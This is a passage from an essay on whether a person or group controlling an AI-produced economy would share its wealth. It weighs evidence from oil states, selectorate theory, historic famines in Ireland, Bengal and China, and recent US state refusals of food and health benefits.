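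The effect is also modest. By their estimate, oil income explains about 4.5% of the variation in authoritarian oil states' level of democracy since the mid-1980s. They cite other studies in which oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. Some researchers find the pattern only in the Middle East. If AI income has similar effects to oil income, a country that is still democratic when it arrives has a fair chance of staying democratic, but people living under a dictator at that point can expect less help from later reform.

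### Paying the people who keep a ruler in office

Selectorate theory is meant to explain why some rulers share widely and others share with almost nobody. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that rulers want above all to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. The coalition may be close to half the voters in a democracy, or a few generals, officials and relatives in a dictatorship.

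A ruler can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash or contracts, or with public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everyone. Suppose a health programme costs $1 billion and is worth $500 to each of ten million people. A ruler with five million essential supporters would have to spend $2.5 billion to give them $500 each in cash, so the programme is cheaper. A ruler with only 1,000 could do the same for $500,000. In this example, the ruler switches from healthcare to cash payments once the coalition falls below two million, even though the programme is worth five times what it costs.

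The size of the selectorate matters too. A ruler who needs 100 supporters can keep them loyal for much less when millions of people could do the job than when only a few hundred could. With millions of possible replacements, each supporter knows that he is easy to replace and that the next ruler might not want him.

A dictator today depends on many soldiers and officials who could refuse to shoot or stop collecting taxes, and he has to pay them well enough that they don't. If AI replaced them, he might need the support of only the few people able to switch it off or take it over, and eventually of nobody. The theory implies that he would cut public goods first, as his coalition shrank, and then private rewards. He could use whatever he no longer had to spend on staying in power as he liked.

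In the theory, rulers share in order to survive, so *K*, the other costs of giving, is negative for gifts to essential supporters. If a ruler's survival were certain, *K* would rise to zero and only goodwill could lead him to share. The theory doesn't specify what he would want in that case. Whether oil states' generosity would carry over to AI therefore depends partly on how much of it was payment for support.

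Some of the sharing in the Gulf was probably a response to the threat of revolution. The simplest version of selectorate theory has trouble explaining Kuwait, where a small ruling circle supports a much larger body of citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added the threat of revolution to the theory in 2010. A ruler can reduce that threat by giving people more, or by taking away freedoms that help them organise, such as a free press. Those freedoms also make an economy more productive, but a ruler who lives on oil doesn't rely on that production, so he loses less by removing them. The Kuwaiti emir's gift to citizens in 2011 looks like the generous response. AI that could watch and police the streets would make repression easier still.

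### Where oil stops resembling AI

Oil wealth is tiny compared with the wealth imagined in the abundance argument. If Norway divided its whole fund among the eight billion people alive, each would get a one-time payment of about $290. No oil state has been able to make everyone rich, so none has had to choose whether to do it. Oil also runs out and its price swings, so a careful ruler has a good reason to save. The owner of a fast-growing AI economy would not have that reason.

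These rulers are also much less secure than the controller in the argument. Kuwait needed foreign armies to drive out Iraq in 1991. Even an oil-rich dictator needs oil workers and police, and must worry about what they want. A defender of the abundance argument can say that rulers like Obiang take so much because they might lose everything at any time, and that a secure ruler would take less.

Insecurity has made other rulers kinder, though. Qatar loosened its sponsorship rules after years of foreign criticism before the 2022 football World Cup, and governments that fear their citizens often pay them. If a ruler had no enemies, the pressure both to hoard and to give would disappear. The experience of the oil states doesn't show whether hoarding or giving would shrink more, because all their rulers have had someone to fear.

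## Famines where relief was affordable

A ruler who lets people starve when he could cheaply feed them is stronger evidence against the abundance argument than one who leaves roads unpaved. But a famine only counts as evidence if somebody could have stopped it at a modest cost. *Poverty and Famines*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1981), argued that people can starve where there is enough food, because they have no claim on it. Sen changed the minds of many people. Most had assumed that famines happened because drought, flood or war had left too little food, and that nobody could have stopped them at a modest cost.

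Sen called such a claim an entitlement. Pseudoerasmus (2015), in *Markets famine stop treating Amartya Sen as the last word*, quotes his definition, which covers every combination of goods that a person can obtain by using his rights and opportunities. Suppose a barber earns $2 a day and a day's rice costs $1. In a bad year his customers cut their own hair, so he earns only 80 cents, and rice rises to $1.50. He can now buy about half the rice he needs, even if the shops are as full as before. A gift of 70 cents a day would let him buy the rest. Labour-replacing AI could likewise leave most people earning too little to buy what they need, even when goods are plentiful.

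### Ireland, 1845–1852

Potato blight destroyed about a third of Ireland's crop in 1845, nearly all of it in 1846 and most of it in 1848. About a million people, one in eight, died. According to Ó Gráda's *Ireland's Great Famine*, the poorest third of the population ate almost nothing but potatoes, and a man typically ate four or five kilos a day. Potatoes were already the cheapest food, so people who lost them had nothing cheaper to switch to.

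Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, and the government in London first offered relief through public works. In the spring of 1847 these employed 700,000 people, but the wages were too low, the jobs often didn't go to the neediest, and underfed people had to work outdoors in the worst months. Soup kitchens then replaced the works and fed three million people a day at their peak. Deaths seemed to fall while the kitchens were open. Gray writes in *The triumph of dogma ideology and famine relief* that the kitchens cost less than anyone had expected.

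The government closed the soup kitchens that autumn anyway. From then on the hungry had to rely on the Irish poor law, which local taxpayers funded. About a quarter of famine deaths were in its workhouses. Parliament had also barred anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre from relief, so many families had to give up their land to eat.

Ireland was short of food during the Great Famine, at least until 1847. The economic historian Peter Solar showed this by adding up the calories in Ireland's harvests, imports and exports. His work undermined the long-standing nationalist argument that Ireland grew plenty of food and that Britain caused the famine by letting merchants export it. Gray, in *Was the Great Irish Famine a Colonial Famine?*, allows that keeping more of the exports might still have saved many lives in the winter of 1846–47, if the government had also found a way to distribute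 them. After that, huge shipments from America made food easy to find, and most of the people who starved in 1848 and 1849 did so because they couldn't afford it.

### What relief cost

Gillissen's *Charles Trevelyan, John Mitchel and the historiography of the Great Famine* quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who put the Treasury's spending on relief at about £9.5 million. Bates (2013) gives about £8 million and adds that much of it was advances the Treasury expected to get back. A few years later, Britain spent £69.3 million on the Crimean War.

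Parliament had also agreed in 1833 to pay £20 million to slave owners. Anson and Bennett's *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* describes the payment as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. The slave owners could obstruct abolition, which Parliament wanted, whereas the starving Irish had little to bargain with.

Mokyr thought that Britain would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives if it had spent about £35 million, half the cost of the Crimean War, in Ireland between 1846 and 1849. Vaguely Interesting's *Guns versus butter* (2011) reports Gray's estimate that relief of about £7 million was less than 0.5% of British output over five years. If so, £35 million would have been less than 2.5%. That is a much larger sacrifice than sharing would require under the abundance argument, but Britain soon spent about twice as much fighting Russia.

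### Trevelyan's reasoning

Charles Trevelyan, the most senior civil servant at the Treasury, ran the relief effort and defended it in January 1848 in an article that treated the crisis as over. His main argument was that if the whole nation paid for local distress, everyone would grab as much as possible and nobody would try to limit the spending. He expected labourers to prefer relief to work, farmers to dismiss their men, and landlords to stop improving their estates, because anyone who coped without help would lose his share. He therefore wanted Irish property owners to pay for relief in Ireland. He also thought the government had been right not to interfere in the grain trade.

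His religious beliefs supported the same view. In October 1846 he told an Irish landlord that Ireland suffered from a deep "social evil" that no human effort could remove, and that "an all-wise Providence" had sent the cure. He expected the famine to force landlords either to meet their responsibilities or to go bankrupt and sell to someone who would.

Trevelyan does not seem to have hated the Irish. In a letter that Gray quotes, Trevelyan boasts of his Celtic ancestry. He blamed landlords more than peasants, and he looked forward to Ireland sharing fully in Britain's prosperity.

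Trevelyan believed that generous relief did people lasting harm, which in the abundance argument's terms makes *B*, the gain to the recipients, negative. A controller who believes this will give less the more goodwill he has, and greater wealth gives him no reason to change his mind. Part of Trevelyan's case depended on scarcity, since he wanted labourers back in the fields to grow the next harvest. Automated farming would remove that worry, but not the belief that free food corrupts the people who eat it.

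### What historians dispute

Ó Gráda accepts that the scale of the disaster would have tested any government, but he thinks ministers' obsession with saving money and their determination to make the Irish pay must have increased the number of deaths. Gray argues that several ministers consciously put moral or economic aims ahead of human life, though he rejects the charge of genocide.

Other historians doubt that Britain could have done much better. Theo Hoppen asked whether any democratic state would have achieved much more, and pointed out that Ireland lacked a developed network of shops and distributors. Mary Daly wrote that more sympathy would not necessarily have greatly reduced deaths. But in 1995 she admitted that she had played down the deaths and Britain's responsibility because she hadn't wanted to seem to support Irish republicans during the conflict in Northern Ireland.

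The soup kitchens are the strongest evidence that the government could feed people on a large scale, because it had already fed three million a day when it decided to stop. Feeding people would not have saved everyone, since most victims died of infections such as typhus and dysentery, but hunger and crowded workhouses made those diseases much deadlier.

*The 1847 Financial Crisis and the Irish Famine* (Journal of Liberal History, 2024) argues that a deepening financial crisis severely limited the government's options. The crisis explains the cuts of 1847 better than it explains the 1849 decision to end direct grants from Parliament. Edward Twisleton, a senior poor law official in Ireland, resigned over that decision. According to the lord lieutenant, he considered himself unfit to carry out a policy that "must be one of extermination". The government in London had known about mass starvation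 since December 1846, so ignorance explains little of what followed.

### Bengal, 1943

Famine killed two to three million people in Bengal, then a province of British India, in 1943 and 1944. Japan had captured Rangoon in March 1942 and cut off Bengal's supply of Burmese rice. British officials feared an invasion, so they removed what they considered surplus rice from coastal districts. They also seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people, which ruined many fishermen and boatmen. A cyclone and a crop disease then damaged the main rice harvest. In Calcutta the price of rice doubled in the five months after November 1942.

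Sen argued that Bengal still had enough food. By his figures it had at least 9% more per head than in 1941, when there was no famine. He thought speculation had turned a small shortfall into a disastrous one by keeping rice off the market, so labourers and fishermen could no longer afford to eat.

In *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, Ó Gráda (2010) concludes that Bengal's rice shortage was real. In the summer of 1943, the provincial government sent thousands of people to search villages, shops and homes for hoarded rice, and they found hardly any that the owners could spare. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July, only 43 involved rice. The next harvest was good, but prices fell less than they would have if merchants had also been releasing large hidden stocks.

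Part of Sen's approach survives this criticism, because although Bengal had too little rice, who died still depended largely on who could buy it. Ó Gráda compared 24 districts and found that those with the worst harvests did not have noticeably more deaths. Crops failed most severely in the west of the province, but nearly two-thirds of the deaths in the worst year were in the east, which normally had to import some of its rice. Prices there rose to about twice the black-market price in Calcutta.

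Other provinces could have sent Bengal more food. The government in Delhi had planned for the rest of India to send Bengal 370,000 tons of rice in a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. Neighbouring Bihar had banned food exports to protect its own supply.

Only London could provide enough ships for large imports. At the end of July 1943, the war cabinet offered only 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and up to 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to be held in Ceylon until further instructions. Bengal was short a million tons of grain, by one of the lower estimates. In September the war cabinet decided that it could not divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest.

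The war explains much of this. The minister in charge of shipping said he had too few ships even for the operations already planned. But General Auchinleck, who commanded the forces in India, told London that he needed food at least as much as munitions, and Leo Amery, the minister for India, warned that the famine was hurting the troops' morale. If the war effort had been the cabinet's only concern, these arguments should have carried more weight.

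Contempt for Indians probably explains some of the rest. Amery wrote in his diary that Winston Churchill considered the starvation of "anyhow under-fed Bengalis" less serious than that of "sturdy Greeks". In November, Churchill answered Amery's last plea for ships with a remark about Indians "breeding like rabbits".

The refusals also rested on the convenient theory that Bengal had enough rice and hoarders were to blame. Officials insisted on this for months, although Delhi's food department had warned London of a coming crisis in December 1942. H.S. Suhrawardy, the provincial minister responsible for food, said he had denied the shortage because admitting it would have caused panic and raised prices. When the governor of Bengal reported that searchers had found only 100,000 tons in large stocks, the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, took it as evidence of how much food was available. Linlithgow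 changed his mind within weeks and asked urgently for imports, but the war cabinet still blamed hoarding. To do so, it had to explain away reports from its own officials, while the students who avoided learning how their choices affected others only had to leave a button alone.

### China, 1959–1961

The Chinese famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). In an earlier version, Meng and colleagues calculated that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive. They also found that more people died in regions that grew more food per head, the opposite of the usual pattern.

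They attribute this to how the state collected grain. It set its demands in advance, took a larger share from more productive regions and could not adjust when harvests fell. Suppose people in one village normally grow 300 kilos of grain each and owe the state 100, while people in a poorer village grow 220 and owe 20, so both keep 200. If both harvests fall by 30% and the state still collects what it planned, the richer village keeps 110 kilos per person and the poorer one keeps 134.

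The government also raised grain exports from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.1 million in 1959, to repay Soviet loans and buy industrial equipment. The 1959 exports were enough to give about 25 million people a pound of grain a day for a year.

Meng and colleagues stress that the central government could not easily gather new information and respond to it. The government was partly to blame for this. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and in 1959 Mao Zedong dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticised the policy. AI could correct the harvest figures by measuring every field from space, but that would do little good under a ruler who punished people for giving him bad news.

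### What wealth and information would have changed

| Obstacle to relief | Ireland | Bengal | China | Would wealth and good information remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | British reluctance to treat the Irish as fellow citizens | Churchill's contempt for Indians | Hard to separate from ideology | No |
| Ideology | Belief that relief corrupts people and that God had sent the blight | Minor | Rapid industrialisation under central planning | Only where the aim was to become rich |
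| War priorities | None | Scarce ships, destroyed boats, food kept for war workers | None | Only if the rivalry ended |
| Ignorance | Little after 1846 | Some, until mid-1943 | A great deal, partly self-inflicted | Yes, if the ruler wanted to know |
| Lack of capacity | Poor distribution, little effective medicine, a financial crisis | Too little rice in the province, too few ships | Little, since there was enough grain | Yes |

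The Irish famine after the autumn of 1847 is the hardest of these cases for the abundance argument. Food was cheap, the government had already shown that it could feed people, and no war prevented relief. A defender of the argument can reply that many opponents of relief objected mainly to the taxes. Charles Wood, the finance minister, said the British people had "made up their minds to pay no more for Irish landlords". If relief had cost a millionth of national income, most taxpayers would probably have stopped objecting, but Trevelyan's argument about dependency would have been as strong as before. The outcome would then have depended on whether taxpayers or people like Trevelyan decided.

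### Votes and newspapers

Sen also argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, because a free press reports hunger and politicians fear losing elections. Ó Gráda cites a study by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess that supports this. They compared Indian states after independence and found that governments gave more generous and effective disaster relief where more people read newspapers and politicians were more accountable to voters. Dan Banik reached a similar conclusion from more recent Indian data.

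China fits the theory, since it had neither a free press nor competitive elections. Bengal mostly fits too. It had an elected assembly, but wartime censors restricted what newspapers could print, and some papers censored themselves. The *Statesman*, Calcutta's most influential English-language daily, for months repeated the official line about hoarding. In August 1943 it published photographs of the starving, which made news around the world. By its own account, however, censorship kept most of the British public from learning of the famine until about late September. The war cabinet refused ships again in September.

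Ireland is a more awkward case. The United Kingdom had a fairly free press, contested elections and Irish members of parliament, and British newspapers reported the famine widely. But only people with substantial property could vote, and most voters lived in Britain, so elections made politicians responsive to people who were not starving. After the general election of 1847, the prime minister, Lord John Russell, concluded that his party had "lost elections" by doing too much for Ireland. The following year, a budget that would have raised British income tax, partly to pay for Irish relief, failed.

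Selectorate theory would predict this outcome, which narrows Sen's claim. A free press and elections protect people whose votes politicians need, or whom the voters care about. A controller who answered to a small, well-informed electorate might still ignore everyone outside it. Self-government may not be enough either. The Netherlands in the 1840s and Finland in 1867–68 both governed themselves, and in Gray's view they handled their famines badly enough to cast doubt on the idea that an Irish government would have done better.

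### Famines that did not happen

At the time, the Irish politician Isaac Butt asked whether the government would have behaved the same way if famine had struck Cornwall instead of Cork. Nobody can know, but the Scottish Highlands are a useful comparison because the potato crop failed there in the same years and government policy was much the same. Far fewer people died in the Highlands. The crisis was smaller, and charities in Scotland's industrial towns sent proportionately much more help and kept sending it for longer. Highland landowners were also more able and willing to feed their tenants, employ them or pay for them to emigrate. The British had given generously to Ireland too in early 1847, but their sympathy faded before the famine ended.

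In Ireland, the potato blight of 1845 and the serious potato failures of the early 1860s and late 1870s caused great hardship but no significant rise in deaths.

This creates a selection problem when we use famines to judge how rulers behave. Suppose rulers face 100 food crises and send enough relief in 90 of them. Historians will mostly study the other ten, and find that relief was late, small or absent in every one. They would find the same if rulers had sent enough relief in only ten. The Irish, Bengali and Chinese famines therefore show that rulers can refuse affordable relief, and some of their reasons for doing so, but we can't use them to estimate how often rulers refuse.

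Crises that ended well don't necessarily show that rulers provide relief when they can afford it, because people may survive for reasons unrelated to their rulers. By the 1860s, for example, Ireland had fewer people and higher living standards, and many of those who might have starved had already emigrated.

Some of the evidence of refusal is also missing. Ireland did not register deaths in the 1840s, and in many homes nobody survived to report them. Gillissen adds that survivors were often too ashamed to talk about begging or the workhouse, and that families may have hidden that a relative had died of hunger.

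## Cheap benefits refused or made conditional on principle

Charles Trevelyan opposed generous relief in Ireland because he thought it corrupted people, and cheaper relief would not have changed his mind. Two other motives depend about as little on what relief costs. Some givers want to punish people who seem to deserve it. Others want to steer recipients towards a better life, so they help only those who live as the giver thinks they should.

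Growth lowers *R*, the cost of the resources given away, but does not change these motives. A controller who wants to punish people has a negative goodwill weight, *w*, towards them, like some of the players who paid to burn other people's money. A controller who wants to steer people may care about them a great deal and still give nothing to anyone who rejects the controller's terms.

These motives are easiest to see when refusing saves the decision-maker very little. American states often face such decisions because the federal government offers to pay for most of a benefit and lets each state decide whether its residents get it.

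### Summer groceries

In December 2022 Congress created Summer EBT, also called SUN Bucks, a permanent programme that gives low-income families $120 per child for groceries while schools are closed. The federal government pays for the groceries, and states pay half the administrative costs. Stateline's *13 states with Republican governors opt out of summer food program* (2024) lists the states that declined to take part in the first summer. Another 14 states with Republican governors did take part, so party alone doesn't explain the refusals.

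| State | Federal money at stake | Cost to the state | State's cost per federal dollar | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | $18 million | $300,000 | 1.7 cents | Refused in December 2023, accepted two months later |
| Tennessee | $75 million | About $5 million | 6.7 cents | Took part in 2024, refused for 2025 and 2026 |
| Iowa | $29 million | $2.2 million | 7.6 cents | Refused for 2024 and 2025, joined in 2026 |

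The cheapest gift in Andreoni and Miller's experiment cost 25 cents per dollar given. At Nebraska's price of a sixtieth of a dollar per dollar given, a governor who weighed only costs and benefits would refuse only if he valued a dollar for poor children less than a sixtieth of a dollar in the state budget.

Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, gave a different reason: "I don't believe in welfare" (Fortune, 2023). He also described the programme as pandemic relief that ought to end. The office of Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, said he was rejecting attempts to expand the welfare state. Other officials gave practical reasons. South Carolina's education department pointed to its existing summer meals, Texas officials said they had too little time to prepare, and Fortune (2024) reported that some states blamed ageing computer systems.

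Practical reasons for refusing can be sincere. Vermont's governor first refused because of the administrative costs, then agreed after federal officials allowed the state more flexibility. If the abundance argument is right, people should behave this way when a gift gets cheaper. Texas's explanation is harder to believe now, because the state was still not taking part two years later.

Pillen changed his mind after schoolchildren visited him and talked about being hungry, although the price had not changed. He said afterwards that Nebraska had to do better. His objection to welfare was evidently weaker than it had sounded. But the children had to be able to meet him, and a controller could easily prevent such a meeting.

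In Tennessee, Governor Bill Lee replaced the federal programme with a state one. According to Chalkbeat's *Tennessee would be required to use federal funding to feed low-income students* (2026), the state programme spent $3 million, or $120 per child, on about 25,000 children in 15 counties, and left out the largest counties. For about $5 million, or $7 per child, the state could have obtained the same $120 for each of 700,000 children. Lee gave up $75 million in federal money to save the state about $2 million.

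Tennessee's legislators eventually overruled him. WKMS's *State lawmakers restore funding for child summer food program* (2026) describes rare agreement between the parties on spending $7 million to rejoin the programme. Pointer reports in *Tennessee approves Summer EBT grocery benefits starting in 2027* that families will get the money from the summer of 2027. Louisiana's legislature had also pushed its state to join, providing $3.6 million after the governor's administration decided not to apply.

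By August 2026, four of the original 13 refusers (Alabama, Iowa, Oklahoma and Wyoming) had joined, while Indiana had dropped out. In *11 States Skipped Summer EBT Grocery Money in 2026*, Ojo counts 11 absent states on the federal government's list. In an earlier count that still included Oklahoma and Wyoming among the absent states, the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) put the loss at more than $1.2 billion in benefits for 10.1 million children. The low price did persuade some states to join, but most of the original 13 refused throughout the three years.

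### A dispute over sweets and soda

Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, objected to the form of the benefit, saying that an electronic card "does nothing to promote nutrition" at a time of widespread childhood obesity. The state's health department, Iowa HHS, made the same complaint about the main federal food programme, SNAP (formerly food stamps), arguing that people often spent their limited benefits on sweets and sugary drinks.

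In 2025 Iowa tried handing out boxes of food worth $40 a month instead. *Iowa to participate in Summer EBT in 2026* (Murphy and Marchel Hoff, 2025) reports the results of an evaluation the state commissioned. The boxes reached 66,786 children, less than a third of those who would have qualified for cards. Families mostly liked them, and 83% said their child ate all or most of the food. But when the evaluators described both programmes, 57% of families preferred the cards and 25% the boxes. The most common reason for preferring the cards was being able to choose the food.

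The evidence also went against the claim that cards did nothing for nutrition. Brookings reports that families in pilot programmes spent most of the money on healthy food. USDA, the federal agriculture department, found that summer benefits cut by a third the number of households whose children sometimes lacked enough food, and that children ate more fruit, vegetables and whole grains. Some families presumably also bought soda. An official who wanted children to eat better could accept that, unless they also thought public money should never buy soda.

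Reynolds joined the federal programme for 2026 after USDA let Iowa exclude sweets and soda. In December 2025, the Office of the Governor of Iowa (2025) presented this as healthy food with the convenience of a card. Associated Press' *Judge rules government can't stop SNAP dollars from buying candy* (2026) reported a court ruling against such limits in June, and USDA withdrew Iowa's permission soon afterwards. Iowa HHS (2026) announced that the summer programme would continue without the limits. The programme was already under way, so its continuation is weak evidence of whether Reynolds would have accepted an unrestricted card from the start. Other states still want restrictions. South Carolina and North Dakota introduced theirs around the beginning of September, according to Richardson's *SNAP junk-food bans begin Aug. 31 in South Carolina* (2026).

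A controller like Reynolds would be much better for recipients than one like Reeves. Reynolds wanted to feed the children and was willing to compromise on how. But her search for a better way left most eligible children in Iowa without the grocery money for two summers.

### Refusing health insurance

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, involves much larger sums. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended it to nearly all poor adults, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that states could decline the expansion. The federal government paid the whole cost of covering the newly eligible for the first three years and now pays 90%. In 2021 Congress offered the 12 remaining states a two-year bonus that would more than cover their share, but ten still refused.

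Miller, Johnson and Wherry (2019), in *Medicaid and Mortality*, estimated how many deaths the Medicaid expansion prevented. Death certificates don't record who was poor enough to benefit, so the researchers used a large federal survey to identify people who would probably qualify because of their income, education or use of other public programmes, and linked them to official death records. They concentrated on people aged 55 to 64, who are old enough for better treatment to make a measurable difference within a few years.

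Before the expansion, death rates in this group followed similar trends in the states that later expanded Medicaid and in those that didn't. From the first year of the policy, they fell in the expansion states relative to the others. The difference was 0.132 percentage points a year, a reduction of 9.4%, and it came from fewer deaths due to disease. According to Medical Xpress (2019), about 3.7 million people in the group had gained eligibility. Multiplying 3.7 million by 0.132% gives about 4,900 fewer deaths a year, close to the researchers' estimate of 4,800.

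Axios (2019) reported that, by the same reasoning, about 15,600 more people would have survived the first four years if the other states had expanded Medicaid too. Miller and colleagues found the same result with several methods, and found no effect where the policy should have had none, which makes it less likely that something else improved health in the expansion states at the same time. Their estimate leaves out everyone under 55.

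Opponents of expansion did not generally think they were choosing these deaths. CBPP's *Medicaid Expansion Has Saved at Least 19,000 Lives, New Research Finds*, from a policy institute that supports Medicaid, cites an official's suggestion that Medicaid gave people a card "without care". Someone who believed that would expect *B*, the recipients' gain, to be about zero, and might change their mind if shown good evidence. Some states also worried about paying even 10% of a large bill, or expected Congress to cut its share later. Others didn't want to take part in a law associated with Barack Obama. The 2021 bonus makes cost a weaker explanation, but we can't use it to distinguish objections to public insurance from party loyalty.

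Opponents of a new benefit can reuse the arguments made against an earlier one. Education Week (2024) noted that governors who rejected the summer grocery money sometimes repeated what their predecessors had said about Medicaid.

### Work as a condition

Arkansas expanded Medicaid, but in June 2018 it began requiring many of the people it had added to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month and report their hours. About 18,000 people lost their insurance before a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed people in Arkansas and three other states and found no significant rise in employment. More than 95% of the people the rule was aimed at already met it or should have been exempt, and many had never heard of it or didn't understand what they had to report.

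The experiment lasted less than a year, which may be too short for people to find jobs. But there were few idle people for the rule to push into work. It did poorly even if the goal was to deny insurance to the idle, because it took insurance from many people who were working.

Congress nevertheless made a similar requirement national in July 2025. Most adults who have Medicaid through the expansion will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, unless they are exempt. States have until 1 January 2027 to begin, so in late 2026 nobody could measure the national effect.

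The same law extended the work rules that already applied to SNAP, and those changes came sooner. In a press release carried by EIN Presswire, *California launches SUN Bucks for summer 2026*, the state estimated that 737,000 residents might lose food aid, with wider work requirements starting in June 2026. In Arizona, SNAP participation fell by 52% between July 2025 and April 2026, according to CBPP. It isn't certain how much of the drop was due to work requirements, but CBPP argues that rising prosperity cannot explain it, since unemployment was steady and real wages were falling.

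### What conditions can achieve

Conditions work better when they require something useful that recipients can easily do. In 1997 Mexico began paying poor mothers whose children attended school and went for medical check-ups. The government introduced the programme in some randomly chosen villages before others, so researchers could compare them. Enrolment rose, particularly among girls old enough for secondary school. Many other countries have since copied these conditional cash transfers.

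Cash may achieve some of the same benefits without a condition. In Malawi, Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler gave some families of teenage girls cash only if the girls attended school, and gave other families cash regardless. The condition kept more girls in school, but teenage pregnancy and marriage were less common in the group without conditions, because girls who had dropped out still received the money. So a condition can benefit people who meet it while excluding some of those who most need help.

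Conditions can also win over people who would otherwise refuse to give anything. News From The States reports that Reynolds joined the summer programme on condition that the benefits follow Iowa's healthy-food rules. A family that cannot buy soda with its card is still much better off than one with no card. Voters may also tolerate a generous programme because they believe the recipients have earned it. If a controller required school attendance or vaccination in exchange for a comfortable life, most recipients would probably accept, and some would later be grateful.

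A condition on which groceries a benefit can buy restricts families little because they can spend their own wages on whatever they like. If people had no other income, the same condition would limit everything they ate.

### Fanatics and the wish to punish

David Althaus and his co-authors study people whose principles leave no room for compromise in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They define fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. By their count, which excludes accidental famines, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of mass violence since 1800. They acknowledge that the count depends on debatable judgements.

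Fanatics often hold what psychologists call sacred values, which they refuse to trade for anything. Offering them money to compromise can make them angrier. If a controller regards feeding unbelievers as a betrayal, telling him that it would cost only a billionth of his wealth does not answer his objection.

Althaus and his co-authors also asked adults in six countries whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering for ever. To count as seriously endorsing this, respondents had to agree, separately choose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the worst people, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

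These percentages probably overstate what people would do. The questions were abstract, the participants came from online panels, and many gave contradictory answers. Only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed met the criteria for the analysis. Endorsing hell in a survey is also much easier than creating one. Still, even 1% of humanity is 80 million people, and a quarter of the participants thought that 7% or more deserved unbearable, endless pain.

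Christiano observed that abundance would make punishment as cheap as help. A controller who wanted to punish the wicked forever might also be very generous to everyone he considered good.

North Korea comes closest to this combination. From the late 1950s its government sorted families into "core", "wavering" and "hostile" classes, largely according to what their ancestors had done under Japanese rule and in the Korean War. This ranking, *songbun*, has influenced where people may live, which schools and jobs are open to them, and how well they eat. A United Nations commission reported in 2014 that the state had favoured people it considered important to the regime in distributing food. During the famine of the 1990s, the government cut off supplies early to the north-eastern provinces, where many low-ranked families lived.

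People cannot change what their grandfathers did in 1950, so a low rank does little to encourage better behaviour, though it may deter people who worry about their own descendants. The system also rewards those whose support the rulers need, much as selectorate theory predicts, and a perfectly secure ruler could stop rewarding them without risk. *Songbun* is therefore mixed evidence that rulers withhold benefits on principle. Since the famine, private markets have made it matter less, because people with money can buy food whatever their rank.

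Poverty explains part of the hunger in North Korea, but the government makes it worse by choice. Althaus and his co-authors estimate that it spends about a quarter of a national income of only $30 billion on its armed forces and nuclear programme, while nearly half the population is malnourished. Fear of invasion accounts for some of that spending, so greater wealth and security might bring more food, but people the government classes as hostile would not necessarily get an equal share.

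### When there is no work to require

Some of these motives should fade if AI replaces human labour. Officials who support work requirements because the economy needs workers would lose that reason. People also tend to judge the unemployed less harshly when they couldn't have found a job, and after full automation nobody could find one. A rule that paid only those who worked would then exclude nearly everyone, and its supporters would have to abandon it or change its conditions.

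Someone who controls AI-produced goods and thinks people should earn what they receive could require community service or study instead of a job, even if nobody benefited from it. Arkansas already accepted volunteering in place of a job. People who object to unearned food, as Trevelyan did, could object more strongly once nearly all food was unearned.

Steering people could also become easier. Iowa had to rely on food banks to pack its boxes, and shops had to reprogram their tills to stop people buying sweets. An AI system could monitor what each person ate and adjust the next delivery. But some reasons for steering would weaken, since better medicine might make a bad diet harmless and a rich controller could let people waste money without anyone going hungry.

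The wish to punish depends least on the economy. Replying to a reader of the essay on fanaticism, Althaus argued that abundance may make such differences in values more prominent. People now argue a great deal about how to create jobs or make things affordable. When those problems are solved, more of their disagreements will be about what they value for its own sake, and fanatics are the least likely to compromise on that.

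Many of the refusals and conditions described here ended because someone else could intervene. Legislators overruled the governor in Tennessee, and judges stopped the work rule in Arkansas and the limits on sweets in Iowa. South Dakota voters approved the Medicaid expansion in 2022 after their politicians had declined it for years. If a controller answered to nobody, he could hold to the same principles for as long as he lived.

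## Who wins control, and whether they would share

Some kinds of people are more likely than others to win a struggle for control (a selection effect), so the winner may not resemble today's billionaires or the students in dictator games.

### How far a contest can tilt the odds

Suppose that one contender in 100 is ruthless, meaning willing to lie, break the law or hurt people in order to win, and that a ruthless contender is 20 times as likely as any other to seize control. This works like a lottery in which the ruthless contender holds 20 tickets and the other 99 hold one each. He has 20 of the 119 tickets, so about 17% of winners are ruthless. In general, if a fraction *p* of contenders are ruthless and each is *r* times as likely to win as anyone else,

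ruthless share of winners = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

| Advantage of ruthless contenders | If 1 in 100 contenders is ruthless | If 1 in 10 is ruthless |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2% | 18% |
| 5 times | 5% | 36% |
| 20 times | 17% | 69% |
| 100 times | 50% | 92% |

If ruthless contenders have a twofold advantage, they produce about as many ruthless winners as they would with a 20-fold advantage and a tenth of the numbers. The share of winners who are ruthless therefore depends heavily on who chooses to compete. Small advantages also multiply. If the way to the top has five stages and a ruthless person is twice as likely as others to get through each, he is 32 times as likely to get through them all. With one ruthless contender in 100, about 24% of winners would then be ruthless.

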